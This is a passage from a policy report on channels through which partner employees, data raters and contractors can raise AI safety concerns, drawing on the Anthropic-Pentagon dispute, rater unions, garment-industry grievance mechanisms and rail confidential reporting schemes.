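A developer may also need a partner to tell it how customers use its model. Anthropic began offering Claude to the US Defense Department in 2024 through Palantir, a data software company. In early 2026 Anthropic and the department had a dispute, partly over whether Anthropic had asked Palantir about the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

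Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, said Palantir had told the Pentagon about Anthropic's inquiry. Anthropic denies his account. It told Fortune that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The Pentagon's chief spokesman confirmed that the Pentagon was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic.

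The rest comes from people the press did not name:

- Two sources said the military used Claude during the operation, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026).
- The Wall Street Journal's sources said that an Anthropic employee afterwards asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had used it, as SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* relates. The Journal could not establish exactly what Claude did.
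- Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* places the conversation at a regular check-in between the companies.
- The Palantir executive reportedly took the question as disapproval and sent details to the Pentagon.

Nobody has published the wording of the exchange, so it could have been a neutral technical question or a veiled objection. The dispute was also about the companies' contracts, which limited some military uses. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports a senior official saying that it would be unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's Dario Amodei that no company could object to particular uses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). An army has good reason not to want a supplier reviewing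 its operations.

These accounts involve no whistleblower, but they suggest a risk for anyone at a partner company who might become one. If the anonymous accounts are right, a question between two companies reached their most powerful customer and helped put a contract in danger. An engineer at a partner who warns the developer that a customer is breaking its rules would have to expect that the warning could also reach that customer. If the details are classified, telling the developer could also be a crime. A federal law, 10 USC 4701, protects employees of defence contractors who tell an inspector general, or certain other recipients, about lawbreaking connected with a defence contract or about a substantial and specific danger to the public. It would not protect a report that showed only that a customer had broken a private company's terms of use.

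### Microsoft's channel for concerns about technology

Microsoft opened a more suitable internal channel in November 2025, after controversy over its work in the Middle East. Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff that they could request a "Trusted Technology Review" through the existing Integrity Portal. More than 200,000 workers can use the channel, according to Newsio's *Microsoft letting employees raise concerns about products after Middle East controversy* (2025). GeekWire reported that Smith also promised a stronger review of some business before Microsoft signs contracts. In September, Microsoft had disabled services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations published in The Guardian, according to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

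The portal lets people check the status of a report, which Jones could not do with the responsible AI office. It also accepts anonymous reports, though Microsoft's *How to report a concern* says this depends on the law of the person's country.

Employees can use the new option to report practices that may violate Microsoft's policies on developing and deploying "our technology", according to the memo quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft now lets employees raise concerns anonymously*. The India test would probably have qualified if company policy required the joint review. Jones could have argued that Copilot Designer broke Microsoft's standards for responsible AI. The wording applies less clearly to a fault in another developer's model. An engineer who thinks xAI hid a test result from Microsoft would not be reporting a Microsoft practice unless Microsoft kept selling the model after hearing of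 the concern.

Reports go to Microsoft's own central team. The memo's published wording does not commit that team to forward a report to the developer or to tell the employee what the developer said.

### Which policy and which law cover the engineer

Suppose an engineer at a cloud partner sees in the logs that a developer's chatbot has been recommending a toxic dose of a painkiller to thousands of customers. His employer's policy governs how he raises the problem and whether he may speak publicly. The developer's policy covers him only if it includes partners' staff, and some supplier hotlines may not be open to resellers. He could therefore follow his employer's policy exactly without reaching anyone who can retrain the model.

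The law protects him mainly against his own employer, and how well depends on where he works and what he reports. Washington state, where Microsoft is based, has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Its courts let employees sue if a company violates a clear public policy by dismissing them for whistleblowing, but an order to delete a post is not a dismissal. The federal protection in *Lawson v. FMR* would help him only if he were reporting fraud.

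British and EU law can protect an employee of a cloud or commercial partner who reports directly to the AI developer. In the United States, the employee is often safest telling a responsible person at their own company, or a public authority if they suspect that someone has broken the law. Sending the logs directly to the developer could expose customers' data, and showing a customer the developer's test results could breach the partner's contract with the developer.

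### What a joint channel would need

A joint channel would need one case number that both companies recognise, and a rule that neither may close a case because the product belongs to the other. The first recipient would transfer the report, confirm that somebody had accepted it, and remain responsible for answering the engineer. Under these rules, Microsoft's security team would have had to pass Jones's report to OpenAI itself on 1 December, instead of leaving him to find a web form.

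The companies would also have to test for the same problem. For an image generator, they would run the reported prompts on the underlying model and on each company's finished product, then tell the engineer which of these failed. If the model produces the harmful image and only one product blocks it, the developer can work on the model while the seller of the other product adds a filter. Someone at each company needs the authority to pause sales during this work.

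Both companies would have to promise not to retaliate, including by asking the other company to move an engineer off a project. The developer usually needs the prompt and the output, but not the engineer's name. Customer data needs similar care, and classified work needs a recipient with the right clearance, probably an inspector general. These rules would slow some reports, so reports of urgent danger should go to both companies' safety teams immediately, with unnecessary customer details removed.

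The Deployment Safety Board could host such a channel, because it already joined Microsoft and OpenAI. But Kokotajlo's complaint was partly about that board's failure to act, and both companies earn money when a launch goes ahead. An engineer therefore needs a way to appeal to someone whose pay does not depend on the partnership. Independent directors at either company could hear the first appeal. If the companies disagree about who must fix a fault, or agree too readily to leave it alone, the case should go to an outside body that can test the model and the product together.

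## Unions and worker associations as a route for safety concerns

A rater who is afraid to report a fault alone, or who has seen it only once, can take it to a union or worker association. Several of these now exist for people who train and moderate AI systems. They have won pay rises and a few contracts, but their public demands have rarely been about the models.

### What an organisation adds to a single report

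A union or worker association can help workers raise a concern without identifying themselves individually. In April 2025, raters at GlobalLogic, the outsourcing firm that works on Google's Gemini, wrote to both companies about pay. They signed the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* as "The Generalist Raters & Super Raters Teams", a group of about 1,800 people, so managers could not tell from the signature whom to blame. A letter about the painkiller advice could be signed the same way, although an item number in it might still identify the rater.

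A union can also pool what its members know. Raters who work from home may never meet, but Google's raters began meeting and organising online in 2022 with union help, according to Michigan Public (2023). The GlobalLogic letter came with the results of the raters' own survey, in which 70% of those promoted had received no raise, a pattern no rater could have seen from a single payslip. Raters could use the same survey to find out who else has seen the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose.

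Unions can also take legal action for workers who are punished for speaking out. In 2023 the outsourcing firm Telus Digital suspended a German moderator who had spoken to the Bundestag, the German parliament, about his working conditions. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* describes how his union took legal action and got him reinstated. Some companies try to block this kind of help in advance. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, cites a report that a platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action.

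A union can also bargain for a reporting channel. Teleperformance, an outsourcing firm with 490,000 employees, signed a global agreement with UNI Global Union in 2022 and promised not to oppose organising. Its moderators in Colombia have since won a collective agreement. A similar agreement could include a clause on reporting dangerous outputs, which the firm could not quietly rewrite as it can a company policy.

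Confidentiality agreements limit what workers can tell a union. Most whistleblower laws do not list unions as recipients of protected reports, so a rater who sends a model's answer to a union officer may breach her contract. UNI Global Union wants companies to tell moderators that confidentiality agreements do not cover their well-being, treatment at work or union rights. That would free a rater to talk about her deadlines, but not necessarily about the model's answer.

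### Google's raters and the GlobalLogic dispute

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, admits employees of Google and its suppliers in the United States and Canada. Its clearest success for raters came in 2023, when the supplier RaterLabs raised pay from as little as $10 an hour to $14 or $14.50, according to Computer Weekly's *Unionised contract workers who train Google’s AI win pay rise*. NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable* reports that in December 2024, a team at Accenture that works on Google Help became the first group the union represents to secure a contract.

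At GlobalLogic the union has had a much harder time. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes how Ricardo Levario and other members sent colleagues a survey on pay and conditions through the company's social channels in January 2025. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the channels during working hours. In a recorded meeting, a manager encouraged raters to keep chatting about films, food and pets, but not about money or benefits. The next day, Levario filed his whistleblower complaint with Hitachi, GlobalLogic's owner. The head of human resources answered it at 8:59 am on Monday, and Levario had lost his job by 1 pm.

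Union membership tripled. Michael Bailey, another rater, recorded a disciplinary meeting, with consent, and shared the audio in a chat for union members only. A team leader got into the chat and saw the recording, and GlobalLogic dismissed Bailey too. A union can't keep its members' identities secret if the employer can get into its chats.

GlobalLogic later forbade content moderators from asking each other too many questions, while still expecting 97% accuracy. This restriction is directly relevant to safety because someone unsure whether an answer is dangerous would most naturally ask a person doing the same job.

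In September 2025 almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic after several had complained about pay and conditions, according to CTV News. Levario and Bailey had taken their cases to the NLRB, the US labour board, which then had too few members to decide cases. The board was ruling again by April 2026, but it appears not to have decided on their dismissals.

### Kenya and the global alliance

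Kenya has two organisations with overlapping concerns. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators and data workers, including some who had worked on ChatGPT, voted in Nairobi to form a content moderators' union. Kenyan moderators have since fought mainly through the court cases against Meta and Sama described earlier.

The Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group for people who annotate data, gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had 1,100 by June 2026. Its president, Joan Kinyua, helped develop Kenya's first model contract and voluntary code of conduct for AI data workers. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) credits the association's publicity with a modest change at the outsourcing firm CloudFactory, which now offers contracts of three or six months on new projects. The association says it met and trained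 around 30,000 workers in six months, far more than its membership. A few minutes of such training could cover how to report a dangerous output.

Moderators from nine countries launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi on 30 April 2025 (UNI Global Union, *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance*, 2025). In June the alliance asked TikTok, Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and others to adopt eight protocols for moderators' work throughout their supply chains. None of the four appears to have adopted the full set. Moderators told UNI Global Union that companies had responded to organising by threatening to move contracts to another country. Unlike a national union, an alliance with members in both countries can at least share information between them.

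### Employees, freelancers and joint employers

American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union, but it excludes independent contractors. About a fifth of the data workers in the Communications Workers of America survey were independent contractors. A platform can drop them for organising without breaking this law, unless they can show that they are really employees. Freelancers who jointly set their prices can also face antitrust claims. A joint warning about a model's answers doesn't set a price, so it may be legally safer for them than a joint demand for money.

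Employees of a supplier have the right to organise, but their employer may be unable to give them what they want. GlobalLogic, for example, can raise pay but can't retrain Gemini. To make Google bargain, the union must show that it is a joint employer. Under the rule the NLRB adopted in 2020, this means that Google exercises "substantial direct and immediate control" over essential terms such as pay, hours, discipline or supervision. The board adopted a broader rule in 2023, but a court blocked it.

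The union won the Accenture case before the NLRB in April 2026, but Google is contesting the ruling that it is a joint employer. Google told Smith (2026), in *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling*, that it does not object to the workers having a union but should not be involved because it is not their employer. Google and the union then asked different appeals courts to review the decision. The result may depend on which court gets the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026).

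These disputes give developers a reason to limit their contact with raters. A lawyer who advised against a direct reporting channel on the same grounds would probably be overcautious, because receiving reports about a model is not among the essential terms in the 2020 rule.

### The contract that ran out

Even a union that proves joint employment can lose its case when a contract expires. Cognizant, an outsourcing firm, had a team in Austin, Texas, that worked on data quality for YouTube Music. Cognizant's contract with Google began in 2019, and the companies extended it several times.

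- In October 2022 the Alphabet Workers Union asked to represent the workers and named Google and Cognizant as joint employers.
- In April 2023 the workers voted unanimously for the union. Both companies refused to bargain, which is the usual way to get such a decision in front of a court.
- In January 2024 the NLRB ordered them to bargain. It had found that Google controlled the workers' supervision, benefits and hours.
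- In February 2024 the contract expired. Some of the workers learned that they had lost their jobs while they were testifying to Austin City Council, as Fortune (2024) reported.

In April 2025 a federal appeals court held that the case was moot because Google and Cognizant no longer had the relationship that made them joint employers, and it cancelled the board's order. Judge Henderson (2025), in *Alphabet Workers Union-Communication Workers of America, Local 9009 v. NLRB*, called the timing "troubling" because the first ruling against the companies came around the time of year when they usually renewed their contract. But she held that letting a contract expire is different from stopping unlawful conduct to escape a court. The companies had also argued against dismissing the case. Cognizant now does some of the same work for Google overseas.

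The union accused both companies of retaliation in separate charges, and the court left the board free to hold Google liable in those. Still, the timing favours the client, because the board took 15 months to get from the union's petition to an order to bargain, and the contract came up for renewal every 12 months. Any reporting channel the union won in bargaining would have depended on the same contract.

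### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to let the people who work through them contact each other, and their representatives, privately and securely. GlobalLogic's raters could have used this right. A platform can build the channel into its own system or provide something similarly effective, and it must not read or monitor the messages. The right covers self-employed people as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

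A rater in Lisbon who sees the painkiller advice could therefore ask others on the platform whether they have seen anything like it, and a union could reach people it could not otherwise find. The directive does not cancel her confidentiality agreement, though, so she would have to be careful about quoting the advice.

The directive requires platforms to inform and consult employees' representatives before they introduce or substantially change automated systems that monitor people or make decisions about them. The representatives can call in an expert, and the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. These systems include the software that assigns tasks and scores raters, so representatives could object to a three-minute limit on medical questions before it takes effect. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account.

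Leila Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament who helped pass the directive, complained to AFP that it does not mention click workers. The omission may matter less than she fears, because the directive's definition of platform work includes work done entirely online. The directive has larger gaps. It covers only work performed in the EU, which excludes raters in Nairobi and Manila, and an outsourcing firm that assigns work through ordinary managers may not count as a platform. In a country that missed the deadline, a rater generally could not enforce the directive directly against a private company.

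### What the organisations ask for

Four published sets of demands show how far the demands of unions and associations have concerned the models themselves. CODE-CWA's *Google Raters Participated in Historic Action at Google HQ* (2023) describes the first, a petition that raters delivered to Google's headquarters in February 2023. The others are the GlobalLogic letter, the alliance's protocols, and the guarantees that the Data Labelers Association sought in its code of conduct.

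| Demands | Pay and conditions | Workers' health | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google raters' petition, February 2023 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GlobalLogic raters' letter, April 2025 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Global alliance's protocols, June 2025 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Data Labelers Association's code, October 2025 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 0 |

Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, the alliance's call for realistic productivity targets is listed under conditions but could go under health. Still, no reasonable sorting would put anything in the last column. The Kenyan association's request that clients name themselves and say what the work is for comes closest, but it isn't in these documents.

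The count of zero reflects less badly on the moderators than on the raters, since moderators mostly judge what people post, not what a model writes. The GlobalLogic raters did mention the "accuracy, safety, and efficacy" of Google's AI, but as a reason to pay them properly. Unions may also raise faults privately. The one public exception is the Appen raters' letter to the Senate about Bard, which union members helped to send.

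Workers with more bargaining power ask for more. About 1,200 employees at Google DeepMind's London office are about to vote on a union, and organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially military ones. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic newsletter article, management says employees can bargain only over hours and holiday pay. That is close to what British law guarantees a newly recognised union (pay, hours and holidays), so the company would have to agree to discuss safety. DeepMind might agree because its researchers, unlike raters, are very hard to replace.

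### Safety as a bargaining tool

When workers who want a raise also report that an AI product gives dangerous answers, the company has some reason to doubt them, because their union benefits if the product looks bad. The union may also drop the safety issue once pay is settled, which is arguably worse because the fault would remain.

The unions reply that bad working conditions are themselves a safety fault. The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity argue that workers' lack of control over their tasks leads to "higher-risk AI systems". They are right about time and training. A rater with three minutes and no medical knowledge will approve the painkiller dose, and so will everyone else on the project. The argument is weaker for pay, since raising a rater's pay from $10 to $14.50 doesn't give her more time to check an answer, though she may stay long enough to get good at the job.

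Granting at least three of the 17 demands would probably change which faults raters catch. One is the alliance's demand for realistic targets. The other two are the calls for stable jobs from the alliance and the GlobalLogic raters, because people who stay learn what a normal answer looks like. The experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues suggests that even generous time limits would leave some faults undetected.

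American law gives unions a reason to combine complaints about a product with complaints about working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed a television company to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Tying the criticism to the dispute reduces the risk but does not remove it. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise, campaigning for paid sick leave, put up posters suggesting that customers might get food made by sick staff, and in 2017 a federal appeals court held that the law did not protect them. A union's lawyer would therefore tell raters to connect any criticism of a model to their own working conditions, which makes the criticism look like a bargaining tactic.

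Raters can avoid some of this by reporting the fault separately to the developer's safety address, with item numbers and no mention of pay. The developer can then ask the model the same question a few hundred times, and the result won't depend on anyone's motives. Google could also test the broader claim that rushed ratings are unreliable by giving half its raters twice as long on the same answers and counting how many more errors they find.

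## Supply-chain grievance mechanisms as a model

Garment workers in Bangladesh can call one number to report a danger at work, and the complaint reaches the foreign brands they sew for, even though those brands don't employ them. The channel grew out of an agreement that unions and brands signed in 2013, after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. This kind of channel is called a grievance mechanism, a process through which people affected by a company can complain and seek a remedy. German law requires large companies to run a similar channel for people who work for their suppliers, and EU law soon will.

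### What the UN expects of companies

Most supply-chain grievance mechanisms follow the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which create no new legal obligations. Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. If a supplier caused the harm and the company is linked to it only through their business relationship, the company doesn't have to provide the remedy itself, though it should use whatever influence it has.

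If a supervisor at an outsourcing firm harasses a rater, the developer is probably only linked to the harm. If the developer's deadlines force her to work unpaid overtime, the developer has arguably contributed to it. Thomson Reuters' *AI protecting human rights* describes buyers' aggressive deadlines as a significant cause of overtime pressure in data work. If the developer's chatbot recommends a toxic dose of painkiller, the developer may have caused harm, but to a user rather than the rater.

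Under Principle 29, companies should set up or join a grievance mechanism that people who may be harmed can use directly, without trying another route first. A complaint does not have to amount to a human rights abuse. Companies should look for patterns in the complaints, and should not use the mechanism to weaken unions or keep people out of court.

Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective mechanism. Each can become a question about a channel for raters.

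| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | Can the developer or the platform interfere with a report about itself? |
| Accessible | Do raters in every country know about the channel, and can they use it without knowing the client's name? |
| Predictable | Does each stage have a deadline, and do raters know what the outcome could be? |
| Equitable | Can a rater get expert advice, or does only the developer have any? |
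| Transparent | Does the rater hear how the report is going, and does the public see figures? |
| Rights-compatible | Does the outcome respect everyone's rights, including those of a user whose conversation is in the report? |
| Source of continuous learning | Does anyone compare reports and change the guidelines or the training as a result? |
| Based on dialogue | Did raters help to design the channel? |

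The last criterion applies only to mechanisms that companies help to run. The United Nations adds that a company cannot legitimately decide on its own the outcome of a complaint against it, so an independent third party should make any ruling. By these standards, OpenAI's Integrity Line is fairly accessible. It is less predictable because safety reports have no deadlines, and less transparent because OpenAI publishes no figures, and OpenAI alone decides the outcome.

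### How the garment channel handles a complaint

The International Accord is a legally binding contract between clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. In September 2026 it had 300 signatory brands, which buy from more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. Unions and brands have equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization chooses a neutral chair.

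In Bangladesh, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council has handled inspections and complaints since June 2020. Factory owners help run it, alongside brands and unions. Its *Standard Operating Procedure for the RSC Occupational Safety and Health Complaints Mechanism* (2024) sets out the steps for handling complaints.

1. A worker, or someone the worker chooses, contacts the council by phone, email, post or website.
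2. Staff decide whether the complaint concerns health and safety. This includes wiring and boilers, but also sick leave, forced overtime, harassment and violence.
3. A complaints specialist collects details from the worker, often by phone or WhatsApp, and may then visit the factory unannounced.
4. The council sends the allegation, its findings and the remedy it wants to the factory, the brands that buy from it and the relevant unions, with a deadline.
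5. If the factory disputes the findings, the council investigates further or holds a hearing. If the two sides cannot agree, it issues a binding decision.
6. Staff check that the factory has carried out the remedy. If it hasn't, or if it ignores the council after two reminders, the council can start a three-stage warning process.
7. If the warnings fail, brands must stop buying from the factory, and the industry associations withhold declarations that it needs for exporting.
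8. The council publishes a summary without identifying the complainant.

The procedure even classes telling an investigator "We are paying your salary" as non-cooperation. External evaluators might like a similar rule.

Workers can also complain about retaliation and claim pay they lost because of it. They keep this protection even if their original complaint turns out not to be about safety. According to the International Accord's *Statement* (2025), remedies have included reinstatement, maternity pay, and compensation for injuries and deaths. For a rater who stopped receiving tasks after a report, the equivalent would be an order requiring the platform to send them tasks again. None of the developers' own channels described earlier offers this remedy.

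### Eleven years of complaints

Between August 2014 and November 2025, workers in Bangladesh made 13,212 complaints, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026). Staff had closed 3,775 (88%) of the 4,296 complaints about safety.

Complaints can be closed without a remedy. Staff closed 70 safety complaints in November 2025, of which they had resolved 41. Complainants withdrew 12, and the council listed 10 as "disengaged" and 5 as not sustained. IndustriALL reports that over 1,831 complaints have been successfully resolved, about half the overall number closed, though the two counts may not cover the same complaints.

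The council also received 255 new safety complaints that month, compared with an average of about 47 a month since June 2020. It ended the month with 520 complaints open. An earthquake on 21 November cracked factory walls, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, a channel that people are willing to use can quickly need more staff.

The other 8,916 complaints, about two thirds of the total, were not about safety. The International Accord's *Complaints Mechanism* page shows ten from early 2023, and the council processed none of them. Most of the ten concerned unpaid wages or severance. One worker reported being kicked by a manager, but the factory did not supply any of the signatory brands, so the council gave the worker a government inspectorate's phone number.

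Operators of a channel for reporting dangerous AI outputs should expect a similar mix of complaints. Many raters will first write about missing pay, and if they are turned away, they may not write again when the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

The council piloted a wider remit in 2024 with 100 brands and 503 factories. It took on 330 complaints about matters such as wages and contracts, fully resolved 139 and partly resolved 46. When the pilot ended, it passed 133 unfinished cases to the brands. The Accord announced a permanent expansion for November 2025. But BGMEA, the manufacturers' association, told its members not to respond to such complaints, according to B Mirror's *BGMEA, RSC Clash Over Labour Rights Monitoring*. By February 2026 the expansion was on hold. Giving suppliers a share in running a channel helps investigators get into factories, but it also lets suppliers resist changes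 they dislike.

Complaints can also reveal a danger that inspectors were not looking for. Heat stress is among the most frequent complaints, and in September 2025 the Accord's steering committee decided to add it to factory inspections. The International Accord's *Pakistan Accord Supplier Advisory Board Reaffirms Strong Support for Workplace Safety* says brands were also interested in the subject, so complaints were not the only reason for the decision. A single complaint of feeling faint, like a single rater's report of a bad answer, is weak evidence until others report the same thing.

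### Channels that few people use

Workers may not use a channel even when one exists. EU Reporter quotes an early comparison by the Clean Clothes Campaign, which supports the Accord. Since 2014, the Bangladeshi government's website and app had received 25 complaints, while the Accord had received 1,329. The government's system did not allow anonymity, but that probably explains only part of the difference. The Accord could also threaten a factory's orders, and its staff went to factories to tell workers about the channel. By November 2025, the Accord and the council had held 4,330 factory meetings, reaching almost 2.9 million workers.

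Figures for companies' own mechanisms are harder to find, since a company has little reason to disclose that its hotline is unused. Global Rights Compliance's *From Complaint to Redress* examined the options for garment workers in Pakistan, including company mechanisms. It found that workers had many ways to complain but often did not know which one to use, and many feared retaliation.

Data workers face the same obstacles. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* says platforms often have no clear way to raise a dispute, and that Kenyan labellers on one platform, Remotasks, did not know that Scale AI owned it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third party cos for multinational tech firms* summarises a report by the labour rights group Equidem, which describes alleged retaliation against supervisors who spoke up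 for workers.

A developer that receives no reports from raters can't tell whether they have found nothing or have never heard of the channel. It could cheaply check whether they know about the channel by asking a few hundred of them where they would send a warning.

### German and EU supply-chain law

Germany's supply chain act took effect in 2023 and applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country, according to DIHK's *LkSG* (2025). Section 8 requires them to set up a complaints procedure or join an outside one. Anyone, including people who are neither victims nor employees, can use it to report human rights or environmental risks at the company or its direct or indirect suppliers. The company must confirm receipt, discuss the facts with the person, keep their identity confidential and protect them from punishment.

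The German government wants to cut back much of the act but keep this duty. Its bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2025), would abolish companies' annual reports, retroactively to January 2023. WPK's *Immediate relief for companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act* says the bill would also abolish nine of the thirteen offences. But authorities could still fine a company that had no complaints procedure, according to KPMG Law's *Supply Chain Act reporting obligation no longer applies, sanctions reduced*. The Bundestag first debated the bill on 16 January 2026 and sent it to committee, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026).

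Enforcement has already weakened because the economics ministry has told the responsible agency to apply the act with restraint. Without annual reports, the public would find it harder to learn whether anyone uses these procedures.

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive provides two ways to raise a concern with a company. People who are or may be affected, and their unions, can make a complaint. They can ask for follow-up, meet the company and get reasons for its decision. Anyone else with information or concerns can submit a notification, anonymously or in confidence, but has no right to an answer. A rater reporting the painkiller advice would probably have to submit a notification.

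Omnibus I, an amending law in force since 18 March 2026, greatly reduced the number of companies the directive covers. The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The directive now covers EU companies with at least 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, and non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU, according to CSR in Deutschland's *Omnibus I Directive comes into force*. The amendment also dropped EU-wide civil liability and capped fines at 3% of global turnover. It kept the complaints duty, but DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* indicates that member states may no longer add to that duty. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

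The largest AI developers remain in scope. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing so fast that they will probably pass the threshold before the duties apply, if they haven't already. Of the French companies, Mistral is probably too small, but Teleperformance is large enough to need its own procedure. Many rating platforms are not. The German act covers fewer developers. It applies to Amazon, whose web form for human rights complaints looks like the kind of procedure section 8 requires. It probably doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither is likely to have 1,000 employees in Germany.

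Legislators wrote both laws mainly with factories, farms and mines in mind. A rater in Nairobi could use them to complain about unpaid wages or unsafe conditions. It is much less certain that the rater could use them to report the painkiller advice, because the person in danger is a customer. The EU directive covers a company's own operations and the right to life, so the rater could argue that it applies, but nobody appears to have tested that argument.

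### OECD national contact points

OECD Watch's *The OECD Guidelines and workers' rights* explains that governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must each run a complaints body called a National Contact Point. The guidelines do not bind companies. A contact point offers mediation and can publish recommendations, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

No published case seems to concern data labelling or model rating. In the closest one, UNI and French unions complained to the French contact point in 2020 about the safety of Teleperformance's call-centre staff in ten countries during the pandemic. The contact point recommended improvements in 2021, and Teleperformance signed its global agreement with UNI the following year. The complaint may have helped bring about the agreement, though UNI was also campaigning in other ways.

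The subject matter of the painkiller report fits this route better than it fits the supply-chain laws, because the guidelines include a chapter on consumers' health and safety. An organisation can also complain on other people's behalf. But cases often take a year or more, and the company usually learns who is complaining.

### What would have to change for raters

Supply-chain mechanisms are attractive mainly because coverage depends on the product a worker helps make, not on the worker's employment contract. GIZ attributes many data workers' lack of labour law protection to subcontracting that companies designed to shift risk onto others. A garment worker with the same problem can still use the International Accord. Under the Accord, brands also stay responsible for a factory until 18 months have passed without orders (International Accord, 2023). Under a similar rule, Meta would have kept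 some duties towards Sama's annotators after ending its contract.

The list of subjects people can report would need to change most. A rater who reports the painkiller advice is protecting strangers and, unlike a worker who reports a cracked pillar, is not in danger herself. A mechanism for people with grievances could reject her report because she has no grievance of her own. A raters' channel would have to accept reports of danger to anyone and give her the same right to an answer as an injured person.

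It would also need different rules for closing cases. A garment worker can settle with the factory or withdraw her complaint, which is reasonable if the complaint is about her own sick pay, but a rater should not be able to settle on behalf of people who might take the wrong dose. Once she reports the danger, someone should investigate it even if she loses interest or becomes afraid to continue.

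The council's engineers know about wiring and boilers. A channel for raters would need people who can test models, and doctors, chemists and others to judge the answers. It would also need something like the unannounced visit, which would mean running the reported prompt on the model version in question without letting the developer choose or adjust it. For an unreleased model, the developer would have to agree to this in advance.

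The Accord publishes inspection reports and sends allegations to factories, brands and unions. An AI reporting channel would have to keep dangerous details more confidential. A prompt that produces instructions for a weapon, for example, should go to very few people, and the public summary should leave it out.

The Accord's staff know which brand buys from which factory but keep this information secret, and raters need a similar arrangement. A rater could send an item number to a shared channel, whose staff would look up the client without naming it to her.

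Reporting also takes time, and somebody has to pay for it. The Accord requires brands to agree to prices that let factories afford safety repairs. A developer could similarly pay raters for the time they spend on reports.

None of this solves the problem of who can make a developer act. In the garment industry, the factory is usually at fault, and the brand can cancel its orders. When a model gives dangerous advice, the company at fault is the developer, which is the client at the top of the chain. A shared channel could still discipline a platform that punished a rater, but it could not threaten a developer with the loss of customers.

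The Accord can put pressure on brands because it is a contract that unions can enforce. In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration in The Hague over slow factory repairs, and one of them later agreed to pay $2.3 million. A developer that signed a similar contract could face a claim for ignoring a raters' report. But the brands signed under pressure from strong unions, after more than a thousand people had died making their clothes. Raters' unions have so far struggled to get developers to bargain at all.

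## Safety reporting schemes that include contractors, and what one for AI would need

Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway track and is the client at the top of the supply chain, requires its contractors to join a confidential reporting service. Under its *Sentinel Scheme Rules* (2024), any company that puts people to work on the track must belong to an independent service, have a process for answering the reports that service sends, and tell every worker how to use it.

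These rules apply whatever the worker's employment status. A "primary sponsor" takes on the employer's role for health, safety and welfare, even for self-employed workers, and the rules state that this does not imply direct employment. An AI developer could put similar terms in its contracts with rating platforms without conceding that it employs the raters.

The sponsor must also give a documented reason for dropping a worker. If the reason is an alleged breach of the rules, the sponsor has to investigate and wait for a panel to confirm the decision. But the rules don't guarantee anyone shifts, so a rail contractor can still quietly punish a worker by not offering them shifts.

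### How CIRAS handles a report

The service listed in the rules is CIRAS, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis Service. ScotRail set it up in 1996, according to CIRAS's *Representatives' Handbook* (2016). After a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, every mainline rail company had to join a service of this kind. CIRAS's *About us* puts its membership at around 2,000 organisations. CIRAS is a not-for-profit subsidiary of the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, and takes advice from a committee that includes unions. CIRAS's *Your levy explained* says members pay all of its costs through an annual levy, which has nine bands based on turnover.

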